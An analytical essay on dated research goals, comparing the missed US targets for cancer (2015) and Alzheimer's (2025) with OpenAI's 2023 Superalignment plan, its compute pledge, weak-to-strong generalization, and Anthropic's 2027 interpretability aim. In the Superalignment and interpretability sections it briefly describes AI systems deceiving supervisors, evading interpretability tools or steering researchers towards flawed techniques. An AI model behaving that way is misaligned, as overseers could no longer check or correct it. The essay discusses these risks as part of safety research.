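The economist Richard Nelson wrote *The Moon and the Ghetto* (1977) when Americans were asking why a country that could reach the Moon could not fix the schools and poverty of its inner cities. Nelson thought the comparison misleading. The government could give the Moon landing to one agency, which could draw on strong engineering knowledge and did not have to change how most people lived. Inner-city problems involved many institutions and conflicting interests, and nobody knew reliably what would work. Returning to the subject in 2011, he put more weight on the state of knowledge. People improve their methods fastest when they can run controlled tests whose results hold up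 in real use, which is much easier with a rocket engine than with a way of teaching children to read.

Alignment falls between Nelson's two cases. Researchers can run controlled tests on AI models far more easily than reformers can on schools, but one of the main things they are trying to learn is whether the results will hold in more capable systems. Interests also conflict, as the competition for chips shows. Some alignment work, such as building a system to detect misuse, is close to ordinary engineering, and an Apollo-style deadline is reasonable for it. A deadline for solving alignment as a whole is closer to a deadline for curing a disease that nobody yet knows how to cure.

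## The missed targets for cancer in 2015 and Alzheimer's disease in 2025

The US government has twice set a deadline for overcoming a disease without knowing how to do it. In 2003 Andrew von Eschenbach, director of the National Cancer Institute (NCI), set a goal of eliminating suffering and death from cancer by 2015. In 2012 the Department of Health and Human Services set a goal of preventing and effectively treating Alzheimer's disease by 2025. The country missed both targets. But federal funding for Alzheimer's research grew almost ninefold between 2011 and 2024, while NCI's budget stopped growing soon after von Eschenbach's announcement.

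### Why von Eschenbach chose 2015

Von Eschenbach, a surgeon who had survived cancer twice, announced the goal in February 2003 to the National Cancer Advisory Board, which advises NCI. He did so unexpectedly, in the middle of other remarks, and the board was silent, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Director Defends Goal To Eliminate Suffering, Death From Cancer By 2015* (2003).

He did not claim that cancer itself would disappear. In an interview that May, published in The Cancer Letter's *Von Eschenbach Presents His "2015 Goal" As Logical Progression Of Cancer Program* (2003), he said he had no idea when that would happen. He described cancer as a long process that starts with susceptibility, usually kills only after the tumour spreads, and can be interrupted at many points. Doctors could prevent some cancers, catch others early enough to remove them, and control the rest as chronic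 diseases, much as they control diabetes. He said researchers therefore needed to "just know enough" about cancer, rather than understand it completely.

He defended the date by arguing that progress was exponential. He reminded the board of the puzzle about a penny that doubles every day for 30 days, and said cancer research was somewhere around day 20. The penny is worth about $5,200 on day 20 and about $5.4 million on day 30, so on this analogy 99.9 percent of the progress was still to come. To fit the last ten doublings into twelve years, progress would have to double about every 14 months. He described knowledge, research money and computing power as growing quickly, but growth in these does not guarantee a matching fall in deaths.

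The analogy also made the forecast hard to test. Von Eschenbach expected only incremental improvements until 2007 or 2010, so several years of slow progress would not have counted against his forecast. An alignment plan that relies on AI systems to do most of the research near the end has the same weakness, because outsiders can't tell whether the plan is about to speed up or is failing.

The newsletter's editors told him that his programme would be uncontroversial without the 2015 date, and asked why he needed it. He answered that the whole field had to commit to a timeline and work towards it. When they asked whether 2015 was a goal or a promise, he called it an attainable goal and promised only to pursue it steadfastly as director. By the end of 2005 he was running the FDA and had handed NCI's daily business to a deputy.

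### What the advisers asked

At the board's next discussion of the goal, in June 2003, Ralph Freedman, a cancer specialist, said that unrealistic objectives could make patients and caregivers lose confidence in the institute. Susan Love, a surgeon, thought the goal was valid but asked how anyone would know in 2015 that it had been achieved. Von Eschenbach replied that NCI would have to develop measures, and that deaths from cancer would eventually fall to zero. He declined to write a plan because he preferred to keep planning continuously, an approach he summed up as "ready, fire, steer".

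The wording had already confused people. Another member, Elmer Huerta, had received an email from a man whose wife had died of cancer. The man was alarmed to hear that NCI wanted people to live with the disease, and asked whether it had given up on finding a cure.

Larry Norton, a breast cancer specialist, gave the best argument that the goal was feasible. He pointed out that testicular cancer, Hodgkin's disease and childhood leukaemia had quickly gone from almost always fatal to usually curable, mostly because of new drugs. These are real precedents for sudden progress, but von Eschenbach needed the same thing to happen for every cancer within twelve years. The American Association for Cancer Research also gave him a sympathetic platform that July. *AACR Thanks NCI For Funds, Provides Platform For Von Eschenbach's 2015 Goal* (The Cancer Letter, 2003) reported that the association's officials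 thanked him for a $2 million subsidy at the same meeting. Their support is therefore weak evidence that the goal was plausible.

NCI eventually published a strategic plan in March 2006. *As Von Eschenbach Prepares For New Assignment, 2015 Goal Faces Uncertainty* (Goldberg and Goldberg, 2006) reported that the plan listed 50 steps towards 2015 but did not specify programmes or funding. One step was to "gain a full understanding of genetic susceptibility and cancer causation". This is hardly a milestone, since it may be as difficult as the goal itself, and von Eschenbach had said three years earlier that nobody needed a full understanding. NASA's engineers, by contrast, could attempt their intermediate steps within a few years and tell when they had completed them.

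### Money for the cancer goal

NCI's budget grew rapidly between 1998 and 2003, when it reached nearly $4.7 billion. This growth came before the goal, and von Eschenbach cited the record budget as one reason the goal was feasible. His deputy and eventual successor, John Niederhuber, said in an interview with Goldberg and Goldberg (2006), *Niederhuber Favors Hands-On Management, Revives Old NCI Organizational Structure*, that the budget rose only enough to cover inflation in 2004. He said it was flat in 2005, which meant a real cut of 3 or 4 percent, and that the institute lost a little over $150 million in 2006. Von Eschenbach acknowledged in the NCI Cancer Bulletin that he had expected resources to grow when he announced the goal, and that this expectation had changed.

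Von Eschenbach had also set the goal without much political backing. Kennedy himself proposed the Moon landing to Congress, but the Bush administration never adopted the 2015 goal and promoted other medical research programmes. The goal brought NCI no new money, so von Eschenbach redirected existing funds. For two years he cut the divisions' funding by 5 percent to fund work related to the goal, and he favoured areas such as nanotechnology and the large-scale study of proteins.

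In 2005 Senator Arlen Specter offered to discuss more money and asked what it would take to meet the goal by 2010 instead. *Alliteration And Prayer Were His Tools For Making Progress Possible For People* (Goldberg, 2006) reprints the exchange, in which von Eschenbach put the price at about $600 million a year, partly for 15 more cancer centres. Asked whether that would bring the date forward by five years, he said it would speed up progress and "close that gap, in my opinion". The Cancer Letter reported that NCI then backed off the commitment while maintaining that more money would help. Von Eschenbach could not calculate what saving five years would cost, because he did not know what remained to be discovered. Brainerd Holmes at least had a schedule of flights to point to when he asked for extra money to speed up Apollo.

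In his Senate testimony, von Eschenbach measured progress by the share of patients who survive. Researchers were urging NCI to use the death rate instead. Better detection can raise the survival rate without saving anyone. If a man dies of cancer at 70 and doctors found the tumour when he was 67, he survived for three years. If a new test had found it at 64, he would have survived for six and counted as a five-year survivor, even if he died on the same day.

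### How NCI let the date go

NCI's leaders stopped treating the 2015 date as real in 2006, so nobody had to announce in 2015 that the institute had failed. In February 2006 von Eschenbach said that NCI was struggling with whether it would succeed in 2014, 2015 or 2016, but that nobody doubted the destination. In March, as acting head of the FDA, he told an industry group that he personally would like a health system in 2015 in which no one died of cancer. By May he had dropped the goal from his FDA speeches, and Goldberg found NCI officials increasingly reluctant to mention it.

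That September the same newsletter asked Niederhuber whether 2015 was still the goal. He compared it to the aims scientists write into grant applications, and said no one really knew whether success would come by 2012, 2015 or 2020. The editors asked when NCI would take the goal off its website if it wasn't meant literally. He said he had nothing to add. Although he would not defend the date, he never called the goal a mistake, and he insisted that NCI was as committed to it as ever.

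The American Cancer Society, a charity, also had a goal for 2015 but treated it very differently. In 1996 it challenged the country to halve the cancer death rate between 1990 and 2015. Pharmacy Times' *ACS Cancer Mortality Reduction Goal Falls Short* reported that the rate fell by 26 percent overall, 32 percent among men and 22 percent among women. The American Cancer Society (2016) published an assessment of the result, noting that it had estimated the 2015 rates by extrapolating the trend since 2010. The country was also far from meeting von Eschenbach's goal, since the death rate was still about three-quarters of its 1990 level and part of the decline came before he announced that goal.

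The society then chose a new goal more carefully. It applied the decline in death rates among college graduates to the whole population and arrived at a 40 percent reduction between 2015 and 2035 (American Cancer Society, 2019). The new target is still ambitious, but college graduates have already shown that such progress is possible. The society could report its shortfall as a number because its original goal was a number. That goal also did not depend on one person to defend it, whereas von Eschenbach's lost its main advocate with nine years left.

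### The Alzheimer's plan and its funding

Congress passed the National Alzheimer's Project Act in late 2010, and President Obama signed it in January 2011. The act required HHS to write a national plan and update it every year. The first plan, published in May 2012, had five goals. Only the first goal, to "prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's disease by 2025", had a date. The others included better care and support for families.

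The act provided no money for research, but annual NIH funding for dementia research rose from $448 million in 2011 to $3.9 billion in 2024, according to *National Alzheimer’s Project*, a June 2026 review by GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress. Funding grew by an average of about 18 percent a year, without adjusting for inflation.

The research produced useful results. In 2025 the FDA cleared two blood tests that help doctors detect biological signs of Alzheimer's. Detecting these signs previously required an expensive brain scan or a spinal tap. Scientists have linked more than 80 regions of the genome to the disease, and have found that lowering blood pressure and exercising reduce the risk of cognitive impairment. More than 100 new drugs were in clinical trials by June 2025. NIH had helped over two dozen drug candidates reach trials, according to HHS's *National Plan to Address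 Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), the latest annual update.

Two approved drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, come closest to the treatment that the goal called for. Both target amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Lecanemab received full FDA approval in July 2023, and donanemab followed a year later. Both are meant to slow the disease in its early stages, and neither is a cure. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, covers them through studies that collect further evidence on their use. Calling them an "effective treatment" would stretch the phrase, although the plan never defined how much benefit a treatment had to provide.

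### How officials described the missed date

Official summaries had begun to omit the 2025 date before it passed. In December 2024, ACL's *HHS Releases 2024 Update to the National Plan To Address Alzheimer’s Disease*, an announcement from an HHS agency, gave the goal, to "prevent and treat" the disease, without a year. The omission may have been shorthand, since the Alzheimer’s Impact Movement, which campaigns for more research, also left out the year when it summarized the plan.

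HHS admitted its miss more plainly than NCI's leaders ever did. In its 2025 update, released in April 2026, it printed the original goal with its date and acknowledged that Alzheimer's was "not yet entirely preventable or treatable". Its wording was still generous. In the paragraph on the missed date, HHS described the goal as preventing *or* effectively treating the disease, although the goal printed a page earlier says *and*. The word "entirely" also makes the shortfall sound smaller than it is, because the plan had asked for effective treatment, which is a lower standard than making the disease entirely treatable.

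The lack of interim goals is a more serious problem. GAO found that HHS had never set near-term goals for the whole project that combined a measure, a numerical target and a date. For several years the department published an appendix with targets and dates for some activities, but it stopped in 2020 because, officials said, the work was onerous and few people seemed interested. GAO found that most entries in the last version would not have met that standard anyway. HHS replied that its agencies already had such goals and that project-level ones would duplicate them. NIH did have documented goals, but GAO objected that separate agency goals don't show whether the whole project is on track.

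Outside scrutiny also weakened as the deadline arrived. An advisory council of federal officials, researchers, patients and carers was supposed to review the project every year. HHS suspended the council's public meetings after January 2025, and 11 of its 12 non-federal members were dismissed that August. The council made no recommendations that year and did not meet in public again until February 2026, when 11 new members joined. Most of the people best placed to ask why the country had missed the goal were therefore gone before HHS published its account.

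No new target date has replaced 2025. In October 2024 Congress extended the project through 2035, but that is the law's expiry date, not a deadline for a cure. Lamont and Okafor, in *Approach for Updating National Plan 2026-2035*, told the council that HHS would update the goals and intended to release a new plan in late 2026. One question they raised was whether to streamline or expand the plan.

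### Did the dates do any good?

Paul Nurse, a Nobel laureate who was then president of Rockefeller University, argued against impossible dates in the journal *Cell* in January 2006. He argued that scientists depend on public trust and have to be accurate about what science can do. He thought von Eschenbach's goal was indefensible even as an aspiration, because scientists would surely fail to meet it and then lose the confidence of politicians and the public.

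Supporters of the Alzheimer's goal can reply that funding increased hugely over its 13 years, and that politicians kept supporting the effort as the date approached. Congress renewed the project three months before 2025 began, when the goal was presumably almost out of reach. The Alzheimer's Association, which had campaigned for the original act, credits that law with later policy victories, including the plan and its 2025 goal.

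The cancer goal doesn't settle whether missed targets damage trust. NCI's budget stalled long before 2015, while the government was restraining spending generally, so the cuts were not a punishment for failure. Scientists and patient advocates within the field did some damage to the goal's credibility early on, when they began to call it dishonest. It is unclear whether the public noticed, and budgets are a poor measure of that. Missing the Alzheimer's goal was also less damaging because its wording allowed for partial success. "Effectively treat" is loose enough for officials to present two modestly effective drugs as progress, whereas von Eschenbach had told the Senate that by 2015 nobody with cancer would suffer or die from it.

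It is just as hard to show that the 2025 target date increased research funding. The campaigners who wanted a national plan also wanted more research, and they might have won the increase without a deadline. Dementia was becoming more common, and federal health programmes spent an estimated $246 billion on it in 2025. Research funding had also started at less than a tenth of NCI's budget, which left far more room for growth. The totals for 2011 and 2024 do not show whether growth sped up after HHS announced the date in 2012.

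A fair test of whether the deadline increased research funding would need a disease with similar costs, similar research prospects and equally determined campaigners, but no deadline. Cancer is a poor substitute because its funding boom had just ended. A rough comparison might be possible within the Alzheimer's plan, since its goals for care and family support had no dates. If research funding grew much faster than spending on those goals, the date might have helped, although the possibility of a cure also made research attractive to fund.

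The sponsors of the two targets did not maintain public, measurable interim goals, even though HHS had 13 years to work toward the Alzheimer's target and a legal duty to report annually. Researchers produced valuable results, but outsiders had no agreed way to tell whether those results put the country on course to meet the 2025 target.

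## OpenAI's four-year Superalignment goal

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced a goal of solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". It assigned this to a new team, Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the compute it had secured by then, whereas the cancer and Alzheimer's targets had come with no guaranteed money. Within eleven months, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had broken up the team.

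### An automated alignment researcher

OpenAI planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that would do most of the research needed to align a superintelligence, and run it on vast amounts of compute. Leike told Filan that this system would first work out how to align a somewhat more capable version of itself. That version would do the same for the next, until one of them could find methods that human researchers could not.

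Leike wanted AI to take over 99 or 99.9 percent of the tasks, because the work left to people limits how much research gets done. If people have to do 1 percent of the work, the same staff can produce at most 100 times as much research, and at 0.1 percent the limit is 1,000 times. But if checking the AI's results takes 5 percent of the effort that the research takes today, and nobody can safely automate the checking, the limit is 20 times, however many chips the company has.

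Leike was hopeful that people could check an AI's alignment research. He told Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast that many tasks, including alignment research, are easier to evaluate than to do. But he admitted that fake research has sometimes gone undetected for decades, and that an AI researcher might nudge people towards techniques that look good but aren't. He therefore saw the team's job as making such a system trustworthy, rather than making it clever. He expected AI that could do machine-learning research to arrive whether or not OpenAI built it.

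One part of the plan was scalable oversight, in which people use AI to help judge the work of other AI. In an earlier OpenAI experiment, people looking for flaws in summaries found 50 percent more when a model suggested criticisms. The harder case is work whose flaws nobody fully knows, such as a large computer program. For this, Leike proposed having a model plant bugs in code and then counting how many a person with AI help could find.

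He also wanted to keep the methods for training a model separate from those for checking it. If researchers train a model until an interpretability tool stops finding signs of deception, the model may only have learned to evade the tool. The team also planned to train some models to deceive people in harmless ways, such as secretly running a command that does nothing, and see whether its tests detected the deception.

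Filan objected that an AI system creative enough to do alignment research might already be dangerous, in which case people would have to solve much of the alignment problem before they could use it. Leike replied that the system could do small, self-contained tasks, such as reading a paper and suggesting the next experiment, without pursuing long-term goals. It also would not have to compete with commercial products, so the team could accept a less capable system if it was safer. This is a good answer for an assistant, but it is less convincing for a system that does 99.9 percent of the research, since somebody has to decide how the small tasks fit together.

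The same kind of system could also speed up the development of more powerful AI. Leike thought alignment would still benefit more because it was the smaller field. Suppose there are 100 alignment researchers and 1,000 people making AI more capable. If each group gains 10,000 automated researchers, alignment's share of the total rises from 9 percent to 48 percent. But if the automated researchers go to each group in proportion to its size, alignment's share stays at 9 percent. Leike's argument therefore depends on how a company divides its chips, which made the compute pledge central to the plan.

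### Success, failure and the dates in between

OpenAI called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and "not guaranteed to succeed". Leike sounded more confident, telling Wiblin that the approach was "pretty likely" to work. He pointed out that language models already understood a lot about what people care about, and that training with human feedback had worked much better than he had hoped. Wiblin objected that a model could know exactly what people want without sharing their goals. Leike agreed that this was the main question, which means that much of his evidence concerned the easier half of the problem.

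When one of Wiblin's listeners asked whether four years was a forecast for human-level AI, Leike called the deadline a middle ground, since nobody knew how much time there would be. He gave Filan some intermediate dates. By mid-2025 the team should have "a good sense" of which techniques could align the automated researcher, and have broken the problem down until most of what remained was engineering. By mid-2026 it should have mostly finished the automated researcher, if AI was capable enough by then. That left a year for the automated researcher to solve the rest. These milestones are more useful than the cancer institute's 50 steps, because each one supports the next. But two teams could easily disagree about whether they had "a good sense" of the right techniques.

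Leike took seriously the requirement that OpenAI convince outside experts of its success. He told Filan that the team was not well placed to audit OpenAI's models because it was part of the company, and that "it's so easy to convince yourself of all kinds of things". He wanted independent experts to check both the models and the team's claims. Outside review is a better safeguard against a company grading its own work than most dated goals have. But the announcement named no judges and set no standard of evidence, so OpenAI and its sceptics could each have cited the experts who agreed with them.

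The announcement also said OpenAI hoped its findings would help it and others to plan even if it did not reach a very high level of confidence in its solutions. Leike similarly thought that failure would be useful evidence about how hard the problem is. He was vague about what OpenAI would do after a failure beyond telling the public, suggesting that it might look for a way to gain more time or change its approach. When Filan summed this up as letting people know and then working out what to do, Leike conceded that it was "a pretty high-level answer".

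### How much compute OpenAI promised

OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Leike told Wiblin that "secured" compute meant everything the company already had access to or had ordered. The pledge was therefore a fixed amount, not a fifth of whatever OpenAI might own later, but it was easy to misread. Crouse (2023) wrote in *OpenAI Is Hiring Researchers to Wrangle ‘Superintelligent’ AI* that the team would devote 20 percent of OpenAI's "total compute power" to the work, and Wiblin introduced his interview in similar terms.

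Counting chips on order made the pledge more generous at the start. If a company has 100 chips running and 100 on order, it has "secured" 200, and a fifth of that is 40 chips, or 40 percent of those it can use today. Leike wrote publicly that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

The phrase "over the next four years" was also unclear. A source familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), for the Fortune investigation *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that nobody had set clear rules for calculating the 20 percent. The source said it could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and most of the promised amount in the fourth.

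The table compares these readings. The first column of figures gives the total promised over four years, as a percentage of the work that all the compute secured by July 2023 could do in one year. The other columns give the promised amount as a share of OpenAI's total compute in each year, assuming, for illustration, that the total tripled annually.

| Reading of the pledge | Four-year total | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
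|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 80% | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| 5% each year | 20% | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% |
| 2% for three years, then 14% | 20% | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% |

Under the most generous reading, OpenAI pledged four times as much compute as under either of the others. Even so, the pledge's share of the company's compute would fall from a fifth in the first year to less than 1 percent in the fourth. If compute grew this fast, OpenAI could wait until the fourth year to deliver the entire pledge, equal to 80 percent of its first-year compute, and use only about 3 percent of its compute that year. This would be a poor substitute for steady support, because researchers have to see the results of one experiment before they can design the next.

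There was a reasonable case for using more of the compute towards the end. Leike told Wiblin that none of the team's methods was ready to run at scale, and that the greatest need would come once it had an automated researcher to run. But a pledge that lets the company leave most of the compute until the fourth year is almost impossible to break before then. Until that year, executives can refuse any request for compute by saying that the promised share is still to come.

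A sceptical listener of Wiblin's asked whether OpenAI was increasing its spending on more capable AI even faster than its spending on alignment. Leike thought the better comparison was with earlier investment in alignment, and said the increase was much more than threefold. This shows that OpenAI was promising a real change, but it doesn't answer the listener. The team was trying to solve the problem before other researchers built a superintelligence, and a larger budget may not be enough if those researchers' budgets grow faster.

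Leike added that the compute was for solving the problem, not necessarily for his team. Another team that was good at running methods on a large scale might use much of it. OpenAI could therefore argue that it had devoted more compute to the goal than the team's own allocation showed. However, it could not fairly count its ordinary safety work on ChatGPT, since it had described the new effort as additional to that work.

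### What the team received

Kahn's half-dozen sources all said the team never got anything close to the promised 20 percent. Its compute came from the company's normal budget, which executives reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between budget meetings, but the sources said executives routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was involved in the decisions.

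The refusals matter more than the low total because the team was asking for more computing power than it got, and one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. A new team of about 25 people might have struggled to use a fifth of OpenAI's chips in its first year, so an unspent allowance would not have been much of a scandal.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Sutskever voted for the dismissal. The staff rebelled, Altman returned within days, and Sutskever never came back to work. Five sources said the shortage got worse after this. They thought the team had lost the only leader with enough influence to argue for its share. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning. Both accounts could be true, but if the shortage came first, Altman's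 firing and its aftermath can't explain why OpenAI did not keep its promise.

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker on the Superalignment team's shortage of compute. According to the passages in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on the team or closely with it said that it had received between 1 and 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of this was on OpenAI's oldest cluster, with its worst chips. Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

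The team's true share of computing power could be even smaller if its chips were older than the rest. Suppose that half of a company's chips are new and work three times as fast as the old ones. A team with 2 percent of the chips, all of them old, has only 1 percent of the computing power. The published accounts do not specify whether the 1 to 2 percent is a share of chips or of computing power.

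That figure is far below the 20 or 5 percent that the first two readings of the pledge would require in the first year, but it fits the reading in which most of the compute arrives at the end. Murati's reported answer is therefore more damaging than the percentage. If she thought OpenAI was saving the compute for later, she could have told Leike to wait. Instead, she reportedly told him that the company could never have kept the promise.

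Nearly all of this evidence comes from anonymous sources, and some of the New Yorker's four may be among Kahn's six, so the two reports may not be independent. Kahn's sources withheld their names because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. Leike wrote publicly when he resigned that "sometimes we were struggling for compute", which supports the general account but not a particular number.

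OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, but it disputed one New Yorker claim, that it kept its better hardware for work that made money. In that denial, OpenAI did not address whether the team received 1 to 2 percent, or how much compute other teams used to pursue the goal. It could settle both questions by publishing the amounts.

The verdict in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in the spring of 2026, doesn't show whether the company kept its promise to the Superalignment team, because the jury was not asked that question. The trial was a chance to question OpenAI's leaders under oath, but the case concerned Musk's claim that OpenAI had violated its charitable mission. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described the central dispute as whether either Musk or Sam Altman could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control. Judge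 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, however, had warned the lawyers that "this is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury sided with Altman, and Musk said he would appeal, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026) reported.

The pledge seems to have helped OpenAI even though the team received little of the compute. Leike told the New Yorker that the effort was "a pretty effective retention tool". In 2023 he had told Wiblin that the pledge was a sign that the company was serious, and that nobody had forced OpenAI to make it. Because the pledge was voluntary, nobody outside the company could enforce it.

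### Training strong models on weak labels

The team's best-known result was *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, December 2023). Nobody can yet test how well people would supervise a superintelligence, so the researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisors and a large model in place of the superintelligence.

The researchers first trained the small model on a task using correct answers. The small model then labelled new examples, with some mistakes, and they trained the large model on those labels. They also trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to see how well it could do. The large model would repeat the small model's mistakes if it merely imitated the labels, but it could do better than the small model if it used them to work out what the task was.

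The researchers measured how much of the gap between the two models the weak labels could close:

(score with weak labels − small model's score) ÷ (score with correct answers − small model's score)

For example, suppose the small model gets 60 percent of the answers right, and the large model gets 90 percent after training on correct answers. If the large model gets 75 percent after training on the small model's labels, it has recovered 15 of the 30 percentage points, or half the gap.

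The large models consistently did better than the small ones that supervised them, but simple training left them well short of their full ability. One remedy was to reward the large model for keeping its own confident answers when they conflicted with the small model's labels. With this change, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on a set of language tasks, with a supervisor only about as capable as GPT-2. The methods worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, an important weakness because companies use such predictions to train chatbots to behave well.

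Kahn described the paper as getting a less powerful model to "control a more powerful one", but the experiment did not go that far. The large models were not trying to deceive anyone, and the researchers had correct answers to check them against. The paper warned that future models might be better at imitating human mistakes than these models were at imitating a small model's mistakes. A superintelligence could then learn to give the answers people would approve of instead of the true ones, and its supervisors might not notice.

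The paper still gave the team a measure that other researchers could repeat and try to improve, which most of the 2015 cancer plan lacked. It also needed far less compute than an automated researcher would. Leike had told Wiblin in July 2023 to expect a paper on this subject in two or three months, and it took about five. That is a small delay for a research paper, but the paper was much easier to schedule than the four-year goal.

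It is still unclear whether such methods will work beyond human level. Reed (2026) summarizes a June 2026 interview with Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Resolution, a new research organization. Irving thought that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that there was no compelling evidence that they would keep working as AI went from human level to superintelligence. He also thought that full superintelligence could arrive within two or three years. If he is right, there may be less time left than the four years OpenAI originally allowed.

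### The end of the team

Sutskever announced his departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike explained his resignation a few days later. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its priorities for some time, and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Sutskever's message was friendlier. He said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI, according to Goldman and Kahn (2024) in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. The company told the remaining team members that it was disbanding the group and moving them to other jobs. At least six other safety researchers from various teams had left in the preceding months.

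OpenAI presented the change as a reorganization. The company said it had folded the researchers into its wider research division instead of keeping them apart, Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. The same approach had worked before for a different kind of alignment research. Leike told Filan that after ChatGPT succeeded, the work of making current models behave well moved from the alignment team to other parts of the company, where probably more than a hundred people were working on it.

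But those people were improving a product OpenAI already sold, so their managers had an obvious reason to support them. Leike had set up Superalignment to work on "a problem that we don't have yet". Researchers who study future systems in a product-minded group have to compete with colleagues whose work is useful now. A separate team is one way to protect that research, although this team's experience suggests such a team also needs a budget that executives can't easily cut.

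Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered Leike's criticism in a joint statement. They thanked him and said that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. Kahn describes their approach as giving much more weight to testing models under development than to theoretical work on making later, more powerful ones safe. OpenAI had created the Superalignment team because it believed that its existing methods would fail on systems much smarter than people. Testing is necessary, and there is a good argument for learning from real systems, but even rigorous tests of today's models can't show that this belief was wrong.

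### Reporting on a goal due in July 2027

The goal did not automatically end when OpenAI disbanded the team, because OpenAI had announced the goal as a company, described the team as its "chief basic research bet", and expected many other teams to contribute. The four-year deadline is July 2027, so OpenAI has not yet missed it. But two of Leike's intermediate dates have passed, and the people who set them no longer run the project.

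In the original announcement, OpenAI promised to share more about its research roadmap but did not specify who would report on the goal, how often, or in what form. The promise to tell the public about a failure came from Leike in an interview, which made it easy for the responsibility to disappear when he left. Von Eschenbach's cancer deadline similarly lost its defender when he moved to the FDA. OpenAI would have been safer putting the promise in the announcement and assigning it to a job rather than a person.

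More recently, when the New Yorker asked to speak to OpenAI researchers working on existential safety, meaning the prevention of disasters that could wipe out humanity, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing," according to Tech Brew. The reply suggests that the 2023 goal, which OpenAI had justified by the risk of human extinction, was no longer a familiar part of how the company described itself, though one representative's answer doesn't prove that nobody at OpenAI does this work.

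A useful report in July 2027 would quote the original goal, say whether OpenAI believes it met that goal, and include the views of outside experts who disagree. It would also state how much compute OpenAI used on the problem each year, in units comparable to the compute it had secured by July 2023. Achieving OpenAI's later goal of an automated AI researcher would not be enough to meet the original one, because a system can be very good at research without giving people reason to trust its alignment work.

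## Interpretability by 2027 and an automated AI researcher by 2028

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI set further dated goals whose final dates have not yet passed. In April Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In October OpenAI said it wanted an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It has already declared the intern goal met. OpenAI's goals concern what AI can do rather than whether people can trust it, but the 2028 goal resembles the automated alignment researcher that its 2023 plan depended on.

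### What researchers can find inside a model

Interpretability researchers began with models that recognize images and found single neurons that respond to recognizable things. A "car detector" neuron, for instance, responds when "wheel detector" neurons are active below the car. Language models were harder to interpret. According to Amodei, most of their neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas, because a model can store more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. Researchers call this superposition.

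Anthropic and others made progress with the sparse autoencoder, a technique that finds features, which are combinations of neurons that correspond to a single concept. Researchers found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and used another AI system to label them. One feature represented hedging or hesitating. When the researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

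Researchers have also traced circuits, groups of features that work together in steps. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the Dallas feature activates the Texas feature, which combines with "capital" to produce Austin. When Amodei wrote, they had found only a few circuits by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions.

He also thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, 30 million features are at most 3 percent of them. Some features matter far more than others, so this percentage doesn't measure how close Anthropic is to its goal. But when researchers can see so little of a model, failing to find a problem doesn't show that the model has none.

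### What would count as success

Amodei's essay includes no test or threshold for the 2027 goal and doesn't specify who would judge whether it has been met. Each of the goal's main terms can also be interpreted in ways that would make it easy or very hard to meet.

A reliable tool has to find real problems without raising too many false alarms. Suppose researchers check a model for 50 possible problems, of which it has two. If their tool detects 90 percent of real problems and raises a false alarm for 10 percent of the problems the model doesn't have, it will report on average 1.8 real problems and 4.8 false ones, so only about a quarter of its warnings will be correct. Engineers with enough time could investigate all six or seven warnings, but a company in a hurry to launch might start ignoring them.

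To say that a tool finds "most" problems, researchers need to know how many there are. They know this when they plant the flaws themselves, but not when they examine an ordinary model. They could borrow a method that ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. If one team finds 30 problems, a second team working independently finds 20, and 15 are on both lists, then the second team has found half of the first team's problems. It has probably found about half of all the problems too, which makes the total about 40. Together, the teams have found 35. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to miss the same problems, and both are likely to miss skilful deception. Counting also treats every problem as equally serious, so a tool could find 95 minor faults, miss five kinds of deception, and still be said to find most problems.

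Amodei's long-run aspiration is a "brain scan" that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that let users trick a model into breaking its rules. He also wants it to show the model's general strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic could make the 2027 goal much easier to meet by not counting deception, but that is the problem people most need interpretability to detect.

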